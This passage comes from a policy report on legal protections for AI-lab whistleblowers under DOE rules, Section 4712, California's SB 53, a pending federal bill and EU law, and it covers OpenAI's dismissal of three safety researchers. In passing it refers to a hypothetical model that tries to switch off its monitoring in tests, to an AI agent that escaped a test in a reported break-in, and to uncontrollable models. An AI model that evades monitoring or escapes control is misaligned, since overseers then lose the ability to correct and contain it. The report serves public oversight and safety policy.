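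The researcher in the invented case would also need to have asked the lab to fix the problem before she refused, and she would have until 29 April to report the danger. Her 2 March email would not be enough because it did not give her reasons for refusing.

Even a protected refusal would not stop the run, since her manager could ask someone else to start it. Her explanation could count as a protected disclosure if she said that DOE had approved the run based on a false report. But the lab could still argue that it dismissed her for disobeying an order.

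### Whether the researcher would win

The researcher made two reports that Part 708 protects and then did three things that it probably does not protect. The lab dismissed her four weeks after she went to DOE, so she should be able to show that her reports contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for those three things alone.

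The lab's case would be strong if it had recently dismissed someone else for giving confidential test results to a newspaper. It would be much weaker if the researcher's manager had written on 10 March that she had to be dismissed, because by then she had spoken only to him and DOE.

She would have until 5 July to file a complaint under Part 708, which might cover the refusal. Section 4712 would not cover the refusal, but it could give her a jury trial and damages if she were willing to risk a wait like Christopher's.

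If DOE let Part 708 expire, researchers would lose this choice and any federal whistleblower protection for refusing work that does not involve nuclear law. An AI lab would be a better reason to amend Part 708, perhaps by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive disclosures, than to abolish it.

### If the model is classified

The government might classify the model's design, its abilities or the test results. The researcher could still use Part 708 if she used a secure system to report the problem to a manager or DOE official with the right clearance. Giving classified results to an evaluator without clearance could be a crime.

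The special law for classified information would not protect a researcher who reported a concern to her manager, because its shorter list of permitted recipients leaves out the employer. It might not protect someone working on a secret model for civilian research at all. A researcher worried about a classified model would also have to connect that worry to a violation or gross mismanagement.

This is another reason to report the omission first. She could probably say that a safety report was incomplete without revealing how the model worked, but explaining why the model was dangerous would be much harder without discussing its abilities.

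### Specific dangers and forecasts of catastrophe

A different researcher who finds no false reporting but thinks the lab's work is too dangerous would have to rely mainly on the phrase "substantial and specific danger". A judge would probably weigh the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm, as in *Chambers*, the Park Police case.

Two warnings about the same model could fare very differently:

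- In seven of ten trials, the model gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent, and on Monday the lab will give 2,000 outside users access to it.
- If the lab keeps building larger models, it may eventually create one that nobody can control.

A judge could test the first claim against the trial records and the release date. The harm in the second would be far worse, but the researcher could not say when it might happen, and other experts would probably dispute how likely it was. Hastings-Woodhouse calls the protection for contractors "promising" but expects this kind of danger to be hard to prove.

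Another difficulty is that much of the harm would depend on what other people did with the model. Gibbons contrasts the direct effect of a nuclear weapon with harm that happens later, when people misuse a released AI system. A lab could argue that the danger was speculative because it depended on a criminal getting access, defeating the safeguards and carrying out an attack.

Real incidents should make some warnings easier to prove. After the Hugging Face break-in, a researcher who warns that an AI agent might escape from a test can point to one that did. But the danger must be to public health or safety, and a break-in at a software company may not qualify. The researcher's claim would be stronger if the same agent could reach a hospital's computers.

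Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help the researcher with the second warning. It could also protect someone who thought all advanced AI was too dangerous and disclosed the lab's ordinary research plans, so Congress would need to limit who could receive the information.

### The lack of settled technical standards

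Addam Pack, the safety manager at the Idaho site, could cite a noise limit in decibels, which gave the judge a standard to measure his managers' conduct against. Nuclear engineers have similar standards. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that designers show they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

An AI researcher has few numerical risk thresholds to cite. The main federal guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that companies choose their own "risk tolerances". The Federation of American Scientists says the country lacks trusted methods for evaluating AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that the proposals contain much less on measurement methods and risk thresholds than on other parts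 of the plan.

Safety concerns in nuclear work do not always involve a simple limit either. Walter Tamosaitis had none to cite when he objected to declaring Hanford's mixing problem resolved. An AI researcher who thinks the lab has not tested a model enough would be in a position more like his than Pack's.

But Tamosaitis could take his concerns to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which would not normally oversee an AI lab. DOE also can fine contractors for retaliation only when the concerns raised involve nuclear safety or worker safety. If a contractor punished someone for reporting that a model was dangerous to the public, DOE might be able to cut the contractor's fee but probably could not fine it.

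### Writing safety duties into the contract

DOE could use the lab's contract to address some of these gaps. Breaking a contract is not automatically a violation of "law, rule, or regulation", so neither Part 708 nor Section 4712 protects every report of a breach. But ignoring an important safety duty in the contract could be gross mismanagement, and billing DOE for tests the lab had not done could be fraud. If DOE put the same duty in a regulation, a researcher could report a substantial violation without having to prove gross mismanagement or fraud.

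The most useful contract terms would be easy to check. A contract could require the lab to send DOE the result of every safety test, including those it considered faulty, at least 14 days before a training run. It could also require the lab to get written permission before continuing if a model tried to switch off its monitoring in more than one test out of 100. The researcher in the invented case could then point to a clear duty, and the lab could no longer defend leaving out the three failures as a matter of scientific judgement.

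A detailed limit that makes sense for this year's model may be useless for the next, and a lab might design its tests to stay just below the threshold. DOE would also need staff who could revise the limits, and its workforce is shrinking. A duty to report every result should stay useful longer than any specific limit.

The contract could also let researchers pause a training run. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could stop a run through one designated colleague, but would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it stopped. She accepts that someone might use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. Either version would make it harder for the lab to accuse a researcher who used it of insubordination.

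A contract cannot expand Part 708's list of who can receive protected disclosures, or extend the regulation's remedies to an employee who faces retaliation for telling an evaluator. It could require the lab to let staff speak freely to approved evaluators, but DOE would normally have to enforce that requirement, because the researcher is not a party to the contract. DOE has seldom penalised contractors for retaliation, so researchers would have reason to doubt that it would enforce the requirement.

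DOE would also have to persuade a company to accept these terms. Bechtel refused to add Section 4712's protections to its Hanford contract, and a leading AI company might have even more bargaining power if few others could do the work. DOE would have the most bargaining power before it signed the contract, while it could still choose another operator. At Hanford, DOE tied a large part of the fee to the deadline for the mixing problem, and it should avoid doing the same with the date of a training run.

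## Laws and proposals written for AI company employees

As of December 2026, no federal whistleblower law is written for staff at private AI companies. California has protected some of them since January, and the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act since August. A bill in Congress would cover the whole US industry, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers pass it first.

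Most federal whistleblower laws that cover private employers protect reports of a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside these laws. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's is broader. An employee who warns that a model is dangerous therefore has little protection in most of the country if the model breaks no law.

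A company that sells AI services to a federal agency is a federal contractor, so Section 4712 may already cover its employees. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it does not expressly require the danger to be linked to the contract. A court might still require a link, particularly if the employee worked only on a consumer product.

Companies can also use contracts to keep staff quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, without a court order.

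### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model.

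Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility for the law's whistleblower protections. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who builds the billing system and discovers the same problem probably does not.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals one of two things:

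- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk"
- a violation of SB 53's transparency rules

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: provide expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to 60 people in separate incidents would not meet this definition.

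Sayidali and colleagues' criticism of the high threshold is fair for warnings about danger, but an employee who reports a transparency violation does not have to predict any deaths. For example, SB 53 forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires the largest ones to follow their own published safety frameworks. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, also protects staff outside the risk teams who report such violations, but not those who report danger alone.

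Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. "A federal authority" should include the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but DOE contractor staff may not be able to report to it safely.

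Developers cannot use contracts or policies to block these reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

Under SB 53, an employee who faces retaliation can sue in state court, where the burden of proof is the same as under Part 708. The law provides unusually strong emergency relief. If there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated, the court can order it to stop while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Under Part 708, by contrast, an employee cannot get interim reinstatement until a judge has found retaliation.

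SB 53 offers weaker financial remedies. It allows the court to award legal fees but has no provision for back pay or damages, so the employee would have to seek those under other California laws. Its fines of up to $1 million are for breaking the transparency rules, not for retaliation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced this bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role and however large the model. They could report:

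- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a violation of federal law during the development or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it, while the company could point to almost any response. A lab that learned its model gives working instructions for a nerve agent could add a warning label and say it had responded.

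This is a weakness, but perhaps a smaller one than they suggest. The bill protects a report of anything the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she would not need to prove that the label was inadequate. Deleting the words would still spare employees years of litigation over what they mean.

An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could move to federal court after 180 days, compared with a year under Section 211. Either side could ask for a jury. An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages. The company could not use a contract to take away these rights or force the employee into arbitration.

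The time limit that Gitau and colleagues describe, six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the important facts, applies to the lawsuit. The employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department under the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline, someone who spends four months negotiating with a former employer could lose the claim.

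The bill also does not mention company shares. Gitau and colleagues note that the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and a senior AI researcher could lose far more in shares than in salary.

BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections.

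Congress could also weaken the protections that AI company employees in California already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. Federal law prevails where it conflicts with SB 53, so the California law's employee protections would remain in force only if Congress worded the override to leave them in place.

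### The European Union's rules

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, which has no separate whistleblower code of its own. The directive sets minimum standards, and each member state enforces them through its own law.

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. A researcher at an outside evaluator could therefore qualify, which is less clear under the American bill. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach.

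A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can often describe the problem as a failure to meet that duty. But the Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market.

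Employees can report inside the company or directly to a public authority, including the European Commission's AI Office. They can go public if the authority does not act in time, usually within three months, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. None of the American laws described here expressly protects a report to a newspaper under those conditions.

The burden of proof is also better for employees. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action. The radiation technician in the earlier example, who lost her job after reporting a broken air monitor, would not need to prove that her manager had read the email.

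The main limitation is that protection depends on where the employee works. An engineer in a company's Dublin office could sue under Irish law. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same information to the AI Office but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

### How the laws compare

| | Part 708 | Section 4712 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | EU rules |
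|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered staff | DOE contractor staff whose work relates directly to a DOE site | Staff of most federal contractors and grantees | Risk staff at frontier developers | Employees and independent contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| Protected content | Substantial violations, serious dangers, fraud, gross waste and mismanagement | Violations linked to a contract, public dangers, gross waste and mismanagement | Catastrophic risks and transparency violations | Security lapses, federal violations and poorly handled dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
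| Recipients | Employer, DOE, Congress and other overseers of the site | Listed federal bodies, courts and company staff who handle misconduct | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and internal investigators | Employer, authorities and sometimes the public |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | Court presumes retaliation and employer must justify its action |
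| Forum | OHA | Inspector General and OHA, then federal court | State court | Labor Department, then federal court | National courts and authorities |
| Damages | Back pay and costs | Compensatory damages, including back pay | Legal fees; other money only through other state laws | Double back pay and compensatory damages | Full compensation under national law |
| Non-disclosure agreements | No express rule | Cannot remove the employee's rights | Cannot block protected reports | Cannot remove the employee's rights | Cannot remove rights or punish a necessary report |

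### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was public by 2 October 2026, when Tech Times UK published *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). The three then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and on 9 October the company publicly defended the dismissals.

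OpenAI said the matter involved a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and was not a response to safety concerns. According to ABC News, OpenAI did not elaborate on what the researchers had done.

Korbak responded to the complaint about his contact with METR by saying that talking to the evaluator was his job. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had come out in late August, about a month before news of the dismissals.

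Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared the dismissals would discourage others at the company from disagreeing openly about safety.

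Both sides could be partly right if OpenAI authorised Korbak to speak to METR but not to share everything he knew. No lawsuit or agency complaint by the researchers appears to be public, so no judge has assessed either account.

### Whether these laws protect talking to METR

SB 53 probably would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR. As a safety researcher, he might well be a covered employee, but the law protects disclosures to a government authority, a manager or a colleague, and METR is none of these. California's general whistleblower law probably would not protect the conversations either, for the same reason.

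SB 53 could help indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promised evaluators full access and then punished staff for providing it, an employee could report the broken promise to the attorney general. The company could face a fine, and SB 53 would protect the employee who made the report, but it would not undo an earlier dismissal for talking to the evaluator.

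Under the federal bill, Korbak would have a slightly better argument. The bill protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes can investigate misconduct. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so a lawyer could argue that METR's staff were working for it. But the phrase more naturally describes people inside the company, and Gitau and colleagues say evaluators often work with labs through unpaid partnerships. Korbak would also have to show that he had reported a security lapse, a violation or a poorly handled danger, not just answered routine questions.

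The European rules let a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A report to METR would count as an internal report if OpenAI had given METR that role, but hiring METR to study one incident does not do so. A private conversation with METR would not normally count as going public either.

If the researchers had also taken qualifying concerns to their managers, those reports could have been protected under SB 53. The researchers could then argue that OpenAI had used its information policy as an excuse to dismiss them. It would help their case if records showed that managers had approved the same kind of sharing, but records of OpenAI dismissing other staff for similar breaches would help the company. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which is not a report, so she would need to point to some other protected act.

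### State claims at a contractor-run lab

If the government took over a private lab in California and hired a contractor to run it, the staff might lose some of their rights under state law. The number of rights they lost would depend on the legal status of the land and the terms of the contract.

Federal ownership of a site does not by itself bar state claims. The Hanford pipefitters worked at a DOE-owned site and won their case in state court. State claims are harder to bring on a "federal enclave", land where the state has ceded its legal authority to the federal government. State laws that predate the transfer generally still apply there, but newer ones do not unless Congress adopts them.

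In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), the Tenth Circuit rejected wrongful dismissal claims by a contractor employee at Kirtland Air Force Base because New Mexico had recognised such claims only after ceding the land to the federal government. Sandia National Laboratories has its main site on the same base.

A contractor might also argue that California cannot regulate a federal facility at all. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), which concerned DOE's uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation. Requiring a lab to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does, looks more like regulating its work than allowing an ordinary wrongful-dismissal claim does. If that requirement did not apply to the lab, employees would have no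 violation of it to report.

| Where the lab is | SB 53's employee protections | Ordinary claims for wrongful dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Company premises, no federal contract | Apply | Apply |
| Company premises, federal contract | Apply unless they strictly conflict with the contract | Generally apply |
| Federal land where California keeps its authority | Uncertain | Generally apply |
| Federal enclave created before SB 53 | Probably do not apply | Only if California recognised them before the handover |

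SB 53 has two exceptions for the federal government. It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. For example, if a contract required employees to report problems with a secret model only to DOE, those employees could lose the right to tell California's attorney general. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a contractor could argue that warnings about a model the government had lawfully ordered did not concern a catastrophic risk.

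### What the contractor rules would add

In exchange, the billing engineer whom SB 53 leaves out could use Section 4712, and also Part 708 if DOE owned or leased the site. Neither law requires a risk of 50 casualties. Staff could also report fraud and wasted public money, and Part 708 would give them a limited right to refuse dangerous work. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, staff could probably use it too, because its definition of an employer includes contractors.

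Congress is also close to strengthening the contractor rules. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would protect contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee. The Senate passed its version in May 2026, and the House passed a similar bill in July. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the House version leaves out intelligence contractors, which could matter for a secret AI lab.

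On 30 November the House debated the Senate's version. The bill won a voice vote, but the House postponed the final vote after a member objected that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Like the AI bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress finishes it.

Contractor status also has a new disadvantage. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. Will (2026) reports in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that a company that refuses could lose its contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional".

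The order does not repeal the whistleblower laws, so a researcher could still report misconduct to a member of Congress. But Tillipman notes that those laws do not protect a company that answers a congressional request against the White House's wishes. If Congress asked a contractor-run lab for its failed safety tests, the White House could tell the lab to withhold them, and Congress might then have to rely on an employee willing to risk their job to provide them.
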